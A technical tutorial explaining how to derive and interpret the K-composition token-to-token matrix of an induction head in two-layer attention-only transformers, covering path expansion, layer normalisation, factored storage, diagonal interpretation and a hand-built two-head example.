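# Reading the K-composition term of an induction head's QK circuit as a token-to-token matrix

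## What do attention heads compute in a two-layer transformer?

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues identified these heads in small models and explained from the weights how they work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An induction head has to find a position whose preceding token equals the current token. In a two-layer model, most of that search is accounted for by a single matrix, the K-composition matrix, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

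A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most such models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs that had zero, one or two attention layers. Each layer typically has 12 attention heads of dimension 64, so the vectors passed between layers have 12 × 64 = 768 entries. The context is 2,048 tokens and the vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens. All sizes below are for a model of this kind.

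### Tokens and the residual stream

The token at position i enters the model as a one-hot vector t_i, a column of 50,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E has 768 rows and 50,000 columns. Multiplying it by t_i picks out that token's column, so W_E t_i is the list of 768 numbers the model has learned for that token.

This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the residual stream as the embedding plus the output of every component so far. In a two-layer attention-only model, a first-layer head therefore reads only W_E t_i, while a second-layer head reads the sum of W_E t_i and twelve other vectors,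 one from each first-layer head. After the second layer, an unembedding matrix W_U (50,000 × 768) converts the final vector into one number per token, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities.

The sum matters because heads read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the separate products. We can therefore trace one first-layer head's contribution through a second-layer head's arithmetic separately from the other terms. The real models, however, normalise each residual-stream vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights, leaving a rescaling that multiplies all parts of a vector by the same factor and so preserves their proportions.

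### One head as two matrices

Each attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, are 64 × 768 and compress a residual-stream vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The fourth, W_O, is 768 × 64 and expands the result back to the width of the stream.

Take a query position i, which does the attending, and a source position j, which it may attend to. The head compares them through the dot product of the query W_Q x_i with the key W_K x_j, where x_i and x_j are the residual-stream vectors that the head reads. Written out, the dot product is

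x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j.

The query and key weights appear in this expression only as the product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, a 768 × 768 matrix, so where the head attends depends on those weights only through W_QK. The value and output weights similarly combine into W_OV = W_O W_V, which is also 768 × 768. If the head attends to position j, it writes W_OV x_j into the stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two products have separate roles. W_QK determines which positions information comes from, and W_OV determines what that information is and how it is written to the destination. If two positions attend equally to a source token, it contributes the same vector to both. Running a model in this form would be inefficient, since W_QK has 589,824 entries while W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. But the larger matrices are far easier to interpret, because queries and keys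 are only an intermediate step and their individual entries have no fixed meaning.

### From scores to attention weights

The head divides x_i^T W_QK x_j by the square root of the head dimension, here √64 = 8, to get the attention score for the pair. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product over 64 entries has variance 64, and scores that large would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. Elhage and colleagues leave the factor out of their formulas. This doesn't matter for reading weights, because dividing every score by 8 never changes which source position scores highest.

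A language model must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. The softmax then turns each row of scores, one row per query position, into positive weights that sum to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), with k running from 1 to i,

where s_ij is the score. The head's full output at position i is the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

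Adding the same constant to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, so only the differences between scores matter. Those differences have to be fairly large. At the last position of a 2,048-token context, if all the other scores are equal, one source position's score must be higher by ln 2,047, or about 7.6, to get half of the attention. Before the division by 8, that is a difference of about 61.

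### What an induction head does

Suppose a sequence has the form [A][B] … [A], where A and B are any tokens. At the second A, an induction head attends to B, the token after the earlier A, and raises B's logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the repetition continued (prefix matching), and its output must increase the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

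Elhage and colleagues tested the heads of their two-layer model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Using random tokens rules out an easier explanation. In ordinary text, a head could often find the right word by attending to whatever plausibly follows the current one, using statistics learned in training. Random sequences contain no such statistics, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

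*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as an exact function. At each position, the function outputs the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. This is stricter than the behavioural definition, which doesn't specify what a head should do when earlier occurrences of the current token were followed by different tokens.

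### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model both the query and the key come straight from single tokens. The key at B's position is W_K W_E t_B, and it is the same key whether the token before B was A or anything else. Compare two sequences of five tokens:

- A B C D A, where the right continuation is B
- C B A D A, where the right continuation is D

From the final A, a one-layer head's score for B is the same in both sequences, and so is its score for D. Including position doesn't change this, because B is second and D is fourth in both. The ratio of the attention on B to the attention on D is therefore also the same, so a head that attends more to the right token in one sequence attends more to the wrong token in the other.

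That argument concerns a single head, and a model might get around it by combining many. Sanford and colleagues prove that the resources this requires grow with the length of the sequence. They consider a sequence of k pairs followed by a question mark. The second member of each pair is an arbitrary bit, and the first is 0 except in one pair, where it is a question mark. At the end, the model must output the bit that follows the earlier question mark. In one layer, the keys and values at the k bit positions do not depend on where that question mark is. Each head combines the bits into one averaged vector and one normalising number at the final position. Whatever the model retains about the k bits has to fit into these summaries, so the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. With two layers, a fixed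 number of heads and a fixed dimension are enough, and only the precision has to grow, as the logarithm of the length.

The theorem is about growth, and counting alone does not rule out a one-layer model of the size considered here, because twelve heads times 768 dimensions is 9,216, well above a context of 2,048. Short sequences leave even more room. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with only two heads to pick out which of two names had appeared once rather than twice. The model reached perfect accuracy, though on a fixed template with 60 possible sequences.

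For language models, the better evidence comes from training. Olsson and colleagues followed models of many sizes through training, and induction heads never formed in the one-layer models. They then changed only how the keys are computed. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head's key at position j is a blend of the ordinary keys at positions j and j − 1, in a proportion that the head learns. With this change, one-layer models learned to predict the 500th token of a text markedly better than the 50th, an ability that otherwise appears together with induction heads. Two-layer models acquired this ability earlier than they had with ordinary keys. The experiment comes close to isolating what ordinary one-layer models lack, which is a key that depends on both the attended token and the token before it.

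### The previous-token head and composition

An ordinary two-layer model gets such a key from a previous-token head, a first-layer head that attends mainly to the position just before the current one and copies that token's information forward. The head can locate that position because the models also give their heads a positional signal, which the formulas above omit.

In the sequence C B A D A, the previous-token head at D's position attends to the A before it and adds W_OV W_E t_A, a transformed copy of A's embedding, to the stream, which already contains the embedding of D. At the final A, the second-layer head forms its query from the embedding of A. If its W_QK gives a high score to A's embedding paired with the transformed copy, the head attends to D's position. The second-layer head's own W_OV then carries D's embedding forward, which raises the logit of D. In A B C D A, the transformed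 copy of A is at B's position instead, so the same weights raise the logit of B.

The copy of A is the embedding of A after the first head's W_OV has transformed it, and the second head's W_QK has to be compatible with the result. Checking this requires both heads' weights, which is why the K-composition matrix multiplies W_OV and W_QK together.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can use an earlier head's output, according to which of the later head's matrices picks it up:

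- In Q-composition, the later head's queries draw on what the earlier head wrote, which changes what a position attends to.
- In K-composition, the later head's keys draw on what the earlier head wrote, which changes which queries a position matches.
- In V-composition, the later head's values draw on what the earlier head wrote, which changes the information moved and leaves the attention pattern alone.

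This kind of induction head uses K-composition. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the first-layer head involved attends mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back, so the one-position shift is approximate. The two kinds of head also tend to form together. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracks every head of a two-layer model during training on a synthetic copying task. Around step 200, as the loss drops, first-layer heads become previous-token heads and second-layer heads become induction heads. We would expect this if neither kind were much use without the other on this task.

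### Notation

Vectors are columns, and matrices multiply them from the left. The vector x_i is a head's input at position i. It equals W_E t_i for a first-layer head and the longer sum for a second-layer head.

| Symbol | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| t_i | 50,000 | one-hot vector of the token at position i |
| W_E | 768 × 50,000 | token to residual stream |
| x_i | 768 | residual stream at position i |
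| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 | stream to query, key, value |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | head result to stream |
| W_QK = W_Q^T W_K | 768 × 768 | where to attend |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | 768 × 768 | what to move |
| W_U | 50,000 × 768 | residual stream to logits |

Much of the code in this field follows other conventions. TransformerLens, a widely used library for inspecting transformers, treats residual-stream vectors as rows and multiplies them by weight matrices on the right, according to a comment in its attention code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/attention.py*). It also numbers layers from zero, so its layers 0 and 1 are the first and second layers here. Elhage and colleagues sometimes do the same. For example, the induction head they label 1:8 is in the second layer.

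In the library's convention, the QK product W_Q W_K^T has the same entries as W_QK above, but the OV product W_V W_O is the transpose of W_OV. Both products are 768 × 768 in either convention, so code that omits the transpose runs without an error and returns the wrong matrix.

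## Which weights are multiplied to get the token-to-token matrix?

The K-composition matrix is M = W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E, where W_OV comes from the previous-token head in the first layer and W_QK comes from the induction head in the second. We derive it by writing out everything the induction head reads, substituting that into the attention score, and keeping one of the resulting terms.

### The derivation

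At position j, a first-layer head h attends to each position k with weight A^h_jk and adds the weighted sum of the vectors W_OV^h W_E t_k to the stream. The input to the second layer is therefore

x_j = W_E t_j + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_jk W_OV^h W_E t_k,

with h running over the twelve first-layer heads and k from 1 to j. The vector x_i at the query position has the same form. Biases, layer normalisation and the positional signal are left out for the moment.

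Before the division by 8, the induction head's score is x_i^T W_QK x_j. Each of the two vectors is a sum of 13 parts, the embedding and twelve head outputs, so the product expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one path from tokens to score. The K-composition term pairs the plain embedding on the query side with the previous-token head's output on the key side. (Among the other 168 is the direct-path term, which pairs two plain embeddings.) Writing A_jk and W_OV for the previous-token head, the term is

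(W_E t_i)^T W_QK (Σ_k A_jk W_OV W_E t_k).

The attention weights are single numbers, so they can move to the front, and (W_E t_i)^T equals t_i^T W_E^T. This gives

Σ_k A_jk t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E) t_k.

The product in brackets is M. Since t_i and t_k are one-hot vectors, t_i^T M t_k is just one entry of M, in the row of the token at i and the column of the token at k. With M[t_i, t_k] for that entry, the term becomes

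Σ_k A_jk M[t_i, t_k].

If the previous-token head attends from each position only to the one before it, A_jk is 1 for k = j − 1 and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to M[t_i, t_(j−1)].

Suppose "Mrs Dursley" occurs early in a text and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. For the source position "Dursley", the term is M[Mrs, Mrs], a diagonal entry. The token "Dursley" doesn't appear in it. For a source position that follows "the", the term is M[Mrs, the].

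The first position in a text is an exception because it has no predecessor. The causal mask lets the previous-token head attend only to the position itself there, so the term is M[t_i, t_1]. If the text began with an ordinary word, a later occurrence of that word would match both the word itself and the token after it, because both positions get the same diagonal entry. Elhage and colleagues studied models that have a special start token in the first position, which avoids this problem.

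### What each factor does

The product is easiest to read from right to left, starting from the preceding token. W_OV and W_QK each split into two thinner matrices, which makes six factors in all.

| Factor | What it does | Shape of the product so far |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | looks up the preceding token's embedding | 768 × 50,000 |
| W_V | compresses it into the previous-token head's value | 64 × 50,000 |
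| W_O | expands the value to the width of the stream | 768 × 50,000 |
| W_K | compresses the result into the induction head's key | 64 × 50,000 |
| W_Q^T | converts the key into a vector to compare with the stream | 768 × 50,000 |
| W_E^T | takes the dot product with every current token's embedding | 50,000 × 50,000 |

Each row of M corresponds to a possible current token and each column to a possible preceding token, so each entry is the score for one such pair. The softmax compares source positions for one query position, so where the head attends depends on how entries in the same row compare.

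The 64 × 64 product W_K W_O, in the middle of the chain, maps the previous-token head's value to the induction head's key. It is an example of what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which are the output weights of one layer multiplied by the input weights of a later one. The model never computes this matrix when it runs, but because the residual stream only adds vectors, the product describes exactly how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. The same holds for layers that are far apart, although layers in between may write something that cancels the earlier layer's output.

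Multiplying all the way out to tokens also gives a matrix whose rows and columns we can read, because they are tokens, whereas the 768 coordinates of the stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with the same behaviour. This would change individual entries of W_QK and W_OV but not M, because each rotation cancels against its inverse inside the product.

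*Birth of a Transformer* (2023), which studies how these circuits form in two-layer models, calls the step through W_OV a remapping. M[a, a] is therefore the score for matching token a's embedding against its remapped copy. Without W_OV, the product would be W_E^T W_QK W_E, which compares the current token with the source token itself. Adhikari analyses this end-to-end matrix for single heads.

### Weights and text

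M is fixed after training, so we can compute it from the weights without running the model. The previous-token head computes the attention pattern A separately for each text, and we need both M and A to score a pair of positions.

One option is to freeze the previous-token head's attention pattern by running the model on a text, recording the head's attention weights, and treating them as constants. Elhage and colleagues do this for a whole model. They run it once to collect all the attention patterns and again with those patterns fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Here we only have to freeze the first layer's pattern, and the formula Σ_k A_jk M[t_i, t_k] is then exact for that text, up to the scaling by layer normalisation. The frozen weights don't show what the pattern would be on another text.

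The alternative is to idealise the pattern as a shift by one position, which gives M[t_i, t_(j−1)] for any text but is only as good as the head is consistent. Suppose the head puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous position, 0.2 on its own and 0.1 on the position two back. The term is then

0.7 M[t_i, t_(j−1)] + 0.2 M[t_i, t_j] + 0.1 M[t_i, t_(j−2)].

If M[Mrs, Mrs] is large, "Dursley" gets 0.7 of it, the earlier "Mrs" gets 0.2, and the token after "Dursley" gets 0.1. "Dursley", the right position, still has the highest score on this term, but by a smaller margin than the idealised formula predicts.

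An induction head may read from more than one first-layer head. In a corrected analysis of their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Each first-layer head has its own W_OV and therefore its own M. To combine these matrices, Olsson and colleagues measure each earlier head's average attention to the previous position on an example text, then sum the matrices weighted by those averages. Because the averages come from running the model on text, the combined matrix depends on that text as well as on the model's weights.

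### The ⊗ notation

Elhage and colleagues write the K-composition term as Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, where W is our M and Id is the identity matrix. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product. For two vectors, as Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, explains, it gives the table of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. A term of the general form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W contributes

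Σ_a Σ_b (A_q)_ia (A_k)_jb W[t_a, t_b]

to the score for positions i and j. The matrix A_q describes how information moved between positions before it reached the query, A_k does the same for the key, and W scores the two tokens that arrive. With the identity in the place of A_q, only a = i survives, meaning that the query uses the token at its own position. With the previous-token head's pattern in the place of A_k, what remains is Σ_k A_jk M[t_i, t_k] again. Olsson and colleagues call terms with the identity on the query side "pure K-composition".

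The tensor would have 2,048^4 × 50,000^2 entries, or about 4 × 10^22, if multiplied out, so the notation is for keeping track of what acts on positions and what acts on tokens. For a text of n tokens, we can stack the one-hot vectors as the rows of an n × 50,000 matrix T. The terms for all pairs of positions are then the entries of the n × n matrix T M T^T A^T. The product T M T^T contains the entries of M for each pair of tokens in the text, and multiplying by A^T shifts them to the positions that the previous-token head wrote to.

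The identity on the query side is specific to models that predict the next token, where the current token is visible and its embedding can serve as the query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text. The embedding at a blank is that of a mask symbol, which carries no information about which token to attend to. The query, like the key, therefore has to come from a neighbouring token, and the largest term has the form A ⊗ A ⊗ W, with W = W_E^T W_OV^T W_QK W_OV W_E. Across the selected induction heads in six such models, this term reached between 2.7 and 8.3 in the attention score, while every other term stayed below 2.4.

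### The transposed form

TransformerLens and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) both treat stream vectors as rows, which reverses all the shapes. With the library's shapes, where W_E is 50,000 × 768, W_Q, W_K and W_V are 768 × 64, and W_O is 64 × 768, the same matrix is

M = W_E W_Q W_K^T W_O^T W_V^T W_E^T.

Transposing the whole product gives M^T = W_E W_V W_O W_K W_Q^T W_E^T, which some people find more natural because it follows the preceding token from left to right. The diagonal stays the same. But the rows of M^T are preceding tokens, so finding the preceding token that a given current token matches best means searching down a column rather than along a row.

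### Layer normalisation

*Further Comments*, a set of notes on TransformerLens, breaks the normalisation before each head into four steps: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, multiply each entry by a learned weight, and add a learned bias. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned weights are fixed linear maps, so both can be folded into the next weight matrix. For the key weights, the folded matrix is W_K D C, where C is the projection that subtracts the mean and D is the diagonal matrix of learned weights. The learned bias becomes a bias on the key. TransformerLens does this folding by default when it loads a model.

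Only the division by the standard deviation is left, and it can't be folded in the same way because it depends on the vector. This isn't a problem in the first layer, where a head reads only W_E t_k, whose standard deviation depends only on the token. We can therefore subtract the mean from each column of the embedding matrix and divide the column by its standard deviation in advance. Elhage and colleagues mention this shortcut for their one-layer models.

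The two embedding matrices in M therefore differ slightly. The right one, which the previous-token head reads, should have normalised columns, but the left one should not, because the second layer normalises the whole vector x_i rather than the embedding alone. Omitting the normalisation on the right multiplies each column of M by a positive factor that depends on the preceding token. This preserves the signs of the entries but may change their order within a row.

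In the second layer, let σ_i and σ_j be the standard deviations of the stream vectors at the query and source positions. The term's contribution to the attention score is then

(1 / (8 σ_i σ_j)) Σ_k A_jk M[t_i, t_k].

For a given pair of positions, every one of the 169 terms has the same factor in front, so their signs and relative sizes are unaffected. If the K-composition term is three times the direct-path term before scaling, it is three times that term afterwards. (Terms that involve a query or key bias are an exception, since they lack one or both of the σ's.)

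Comparisons between positions are less reliable. For one query position, σ_i is the same for every source position, so it cannot change their order, though a small σ_i enlarges all the differences and makes the attention more concentrated. But σ_j differs between source positions, so it can change their order. If two source positions have terms of 60 and 50, and σ_j is 1.3 at the first and 1.0 at the second, the scaled values are about 46 and 50, which reverses the order. Since σ_j depends on everything in the stream at position j, a first-layer head unrelated to induction can weaken a match by writing a large vector there.

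How much this matters depends on how widely the standard deviations vary. *Further Comments* recommends treating the factor as a constant for most purposes, but warns that this becomes doubtful when the circuit under study accounts for a good part of the stream vector's length. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* starts from the observation that the standard deviations don't vary very much across samples, and removes the normalisation layers one by one from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, while continuing to train it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extends the method to GPT-2 XL, the largest version, and describes the usual practice of freezing the standard deviation as an imperfect approximation. In a model without the normalisation, σ_i and σ_j drop out of the formula, but the weights differ somewhat from the original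 ones.

### Storing and expanding the matrix

For one pair of heads, M has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. With twelve heads in each layer, there are 144 pairs.

Nobody needs to store all of that. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such a product as two factors, split at its narrowest point. Here that gives M = L R, with

L = W_E^T W_Q^T (50,000 × 64) and R = W_K W_O W_V W_E (64 × 50,000).

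Together the factors have 6.4 million entries and occupy about 26 megabytes. Row a of L is the query that the induction head forms from the embedding of token a, and column b of R is the contribution of preceding token b to the key, so each entry of M is a dot product of 64 numbers. TransformerLens has a class for matrices in this form, and its documentation, *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, warns that computing the full product takes a lot of computation and can use a lot of GPU memory.

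We can answer many questions by computing only a small part of M. Computing the diagonal takes 50,000 dot products, or 3.2 million multiplications. A text of 2,048 tokens involves at most 2,048 rows and as many columns, about 4.2 million entries. When a question involves every entry, such as which preceding token scores highest for each current token, we can compute the rows in batches. Multiplying a thousand rows of L by R gives 50 million entries, or 200 megabytes. We record the largest entry in each row, discard the batch, and repeat for all fifty batches in the vocabulary.

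The 50,000 × 50,000 product L R has the same non-zero eigenvalues and the same trace (the sum of the diagonal) as the 64 × 64 product R L, so the small matrix is enough to compute them. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) generally differs between the two products. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly used the small matrix for this norm in their own software, which distorted their original diagram of which heads compose with which. TransformerLens computes the norm from the singular values of L R, which it can obtain without expanding the matrix.

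## Why does a large diagonal mean matching the current token against a shifted one?

The entry M[a, a] is the score that a source position gets when the current token is a and the token just before the source position is also a. If this entry is well above the rest of row a, the induction head attends from a to whatever came after a earlier in the text, which is the token it should copy. Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as computing the keys from tokens one place back. Because of this shift, when the query matches an earlier copy of its own token, the head attends to the position after that copy.

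M accounts only for the matching, and the shift comes from the previous-token head's attention pattern, which is also why we can label the columns "preceding tokens". If a first-layer head attended from each position to itself instead, its matrix with the same induction head could have an equally large diagonal, but the induction head would attend to earlier copies of the current token rather than to the tokens after them. So we have to check where the first-layer head attends before reading a large diagonal as a sign of induction.

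### A five-token example

Take the sequence S A B C A, where S is the special start token and the last A is the query. Suppose that the previous-token head attends only to the previous position, that the K-composition term is the only term in the score, and that the entries of M, after all scaling, are 6 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

| Source position | Token there | Token before it | Score from the last A | Attention |
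|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S (itself) | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | A | S | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | B | A | 6 | 0.990 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 |

In the softmax, position 3 contributes e^6, about 403, and each of the other four positions contributes e^0 = 1, so position 3 gets 403/407 of the attention. Replacing B with any token other than A would not change this number. If the first-layer head attended to its own position, positions 2 and 5 would score 6 instead, so each A would get 0.498 of the attention and B almost none.

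With this M, the second A in S A A itself follows an A, so the head attends to its own position and predicts a third A. In S A B C A D A, both B and D follow an earlier A, and each gets 0.497 of the attention. M doesn't favour the more recent one, so the exact task that Sanford and colleagues define, which is to return the most recent follower, requires another term to break the tie. Longer sequences also require a larger lead. With one match among 2,048 positions, a lead of 6 gives the right position only 0.16 of the attention, and getting back to 0.99 takes a lead of about 12.2.

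### Which entries can we compare?

Adding 100 to every entry in row A changes the five scores to 100, 100, 106, 100 and 100, but it doesn't change the attention weights, because they depend only on the differences within a row. We therefore can't tell from the size or sign of a diagonal entry alone whether a row matches its own token. A row with −10 on the diagonal and −16 everywhere else matches as well as row A, while a row with 20 everywhere doesn't match anything.

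Columns behave differently. If we add 5 to every entry in column B, position 4, which holds C and has B before it, scores 5 from the last A. The attention on the correct position falls from 0.990 to 0.73, and C gets most of the rest. The diagonal entry is still the largest in row A, so a check that only looked for the largest entry in each row would not detect this drop. If we add 7 instead, C gets 0.73 and B gets 0.27. M[B, B] also rises to 13, so the average of the diagonal goes up even though the head gets worse at finding what follows A.

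Offsets like these arise easily. Each entry of M is the dot product of a query, formed from the current token, and a preceding token's contribution to the key. A component shared by all the queries adds the same number to every entry in a given column, and one shared by all the key contributions adds the same number to every entry in a given row.

Bias vectors have the same two effects. A key bias adds the same number to all of a given query's scores, so the softmax removes it. A query bias adds a number that depends on the source position, and part of that number is a column offset that is missing from M, which contains only the weights. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that the key bias is redundant. They then tested this on RoBERTa-large models fine-tuned for text classification by overwriting the attention biases with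 random numbers between −5 and 5. On a sentiment task, accuracy stayed at 96.4% when they overwrote the key biases and fell to 70.1% when they overwrote the query biases.

Column offsets can dominate a head's behaviour. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, found that in the later layers of a trained image model the attention maps collapse towards a few vertical lines, so nearly every query attends to the same few places. They then added a learned number to each source token's whole column of scores. For every query, this multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by the exponential of that number, so an offset of 5 multiplies it by about 148. In their models the learned numbers came close to the average score in each column. Their columns are image patches rather than preceding tokens, so this is evidence about attention in general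 and not about M.

It suggests subtracting each column's average from M before looking at the diagonal. In our example, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the average of column B is almost exactly 5, and subtracting it restores the clean diagonal. This helps us check whether the weights match tokens with themselves, but it would mislead us about where the head attends, because the offset is still in the model.

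There is also a combination of four entries that neither kind of offset can change:

M[a, a] − M[a, b] − M[b, a] + M[b, b].

For A and B, the combination is 6 − 0 − 0 + 6 = 12 before we add 5 to column B, and 6 − 5 − 0 + 11 = 12 afterwards. In a text where a and b have each occurred once, it determines how the current token affects the ratio of the attention on the token after a to the attention on the token after b. Switching the current token from b to a multiplies this ratio by e raised to the combination, if layer normalisation scales all the scores equally.

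Comparing diagonal entries between rows is harder to justify. Elhage and colleagues note that QK weights are not comparable between different queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. A diagonal entry of 9 in row B and 6 in row A doesn't mean that the head finds the token after B more reliably than the token after A. That depends on the rest of each row and on the size of the residual-stream vector at the query position.

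### Two other diagonals

Diagonals turn up in two other pictures of an induction head, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Matrix | Rows | Columns | What the line means |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | current token | preceding token | the head matches a token with itself |
| Attention pattern | query position | source position | the text repeats and the head is following the repeat |
| OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E | predicted token | attended token | the head copies what it attends to |

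The line in an attention pattern is a stripe to one side of the main diagonal. If a block of n random tokens repeats, each token in the second copy attends n − 1 positions back, to the token after its earlier occurrence. The stripe moves when n changes and disappears when the text has no repeats, whereas M's diagonal depends only on the weights. Each cell in the stripe draws on a different diagonal entry of M, one for each token in the block. A head that always attended n − 1 positions back would produce the same stripe on this text without matching anything, so one text with one block length can't show whether a head is matching tokens.

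The OV circuit is closer in form to M, since it too has a row and a column for every token. But it uses the induction head's W_OV, while M uses the previous-token head's. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) distinguishes W_QK, a bilinear form that takes two vectors and returns a number, from W_OV, which maps one stream vector to another. So a diagonal entry of M is a score for two occurrences of the same token, while a diagonal entry of the OV circuit measures how much attending to a token raises that token's logit.

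One diagonal can be cleaner than the other. *Induction in Both Directions* examines the OV circuit of one induction head in a masked diffusion model and shows that it looks diagonal on a random sample of 26 tokens. Over the full vocabulary, though, the copied token gets the highest logit for only about one source token in five.

An OV diagonal also doesn't show where the head attends. *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, a post about a small character-level model trained on Nietzsche, describes a head with by far the strongest copying score of the model's 24. Its largest diagonal entry was for the quotation mark, so the OV weights alone suggested that it tracked open quotations. On a handful of test sentences, however, it mostly attended to characters that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, which is induction.

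### The start token

The example needs S because the first token in a text counts as its own predecessor. Without S, in A B C A, B and the first A both score 6 and each get 0.499 of the attention, so the head raises the logit of A almost as much as that of B. With S in front, S falsely matches itself instead, which is harmless because S never occurs again.

The start token also gives the head somewhere to attend when there is no match. In S A B C D, the last token has not occurred before, so our M gives every position a score of 0 and the head copies an even mixture of all five tokens. Trained induction heads attend to the start token instead. They write little when they do this because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, the value vectors at positions used this way are small.

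A column offset can produce part of this behaviour. If we add 3 to column S, positions 1 and 2 each get 0.465 of the attention in S A B C D, and the correct position still gets 0.905 in S A B C A. But positions 1 and 2 use the same entry of M, because S is the recorded predecessor of both. Putting nearly all the attention on position 1 requires either another term in the score that depends on the source token itself, or a large difference in how layer normalisation scales the two positions.

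### A pair of heads built by hand

Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, has a set of exercises that accompanies the framework of Elhage and colleagues. In them, readers write down the weights of two heads that perform induction through K-composition. Exercise 3 concerns models in which position affects queries and keys but not values. Here is one solution for the five-token example.

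In this example, the residual stream has ten coordinates. The first four correspond to the tokens S, A, B and C, and the embedding puts a 1 in the current token's coordinate. Coordinates 5 to 8 start at zero. Coordinates 9 and 10 hold the positional signal (cos 90°i, sin 90°i), where i is the position, so the signal makes a quarter turn with each step along the sequence. Only queries and keys can read this signal.

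| Weights | Coordinates read or written | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, first head | reads 9–10 | turn back by 90° and multiply by 20 |
| W_K, first head | reads 9–10 | leave unchanged |
| W_V, first head | reads 1–4 | leave unchanged |
| W_O, first head | writes 5–8 | leave unchanged |
| W_Q, second head | reads 1–4 | multiply by 6 |
| W_K, second head | reads 5–8 | leave unchanged |

(The constants 20 and 6 absorb the division by the square root of the head dimension.)

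The first head's score for positions i and j is 20 cos(90°(i − 1 − j)). This is 20 at the previous position and at most 0 at every other visible position, so the head puts nearly all its attention on the previous position and copies the token there into coordinates 5 to 8. After the first layer, B's position holds B in its first block of four coordinates and A in its second. The second head's query at the last A reads A from the first block, and its key at position 3 reads A from the second block, giving a score of 6.

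W_OV moves coordinates 1–4 to 5–8, and W_QK pairs coordinate 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and so on, each with weight 6. The product W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E is therefore 6 times the 4 × 4 identity matrix, which is the M we assumed. The direct-path matrix is zero because the second head's keys don't use coordinates 1–4. The exercise doesn't require the second head's value and output weights, and they don't affect M. If they mapped B to C, the head would still attend to B but would raise the logit of C.

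The positional part works only for five tokens. With a sixth, the first head splits its attention between positions 5 and 1 because the positional signal repeats. Slower rotation would avoid the repeat but make neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. With one full turn per 2,048 tokens, the previous position's score would exceed its neighbours' by only about five parts in a million. The exercises use several pairs of coordinates that turn at different speeds, so that fast pairs can separate neighbours and slow pairs can separate distant positions.

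*Birth of a Transformer* gives a construction that doesn't need a coordinate for every token. Write w_k for the embedding of token k, and set

W_QK = Σ_k w_k (W_OV w_k)^T.

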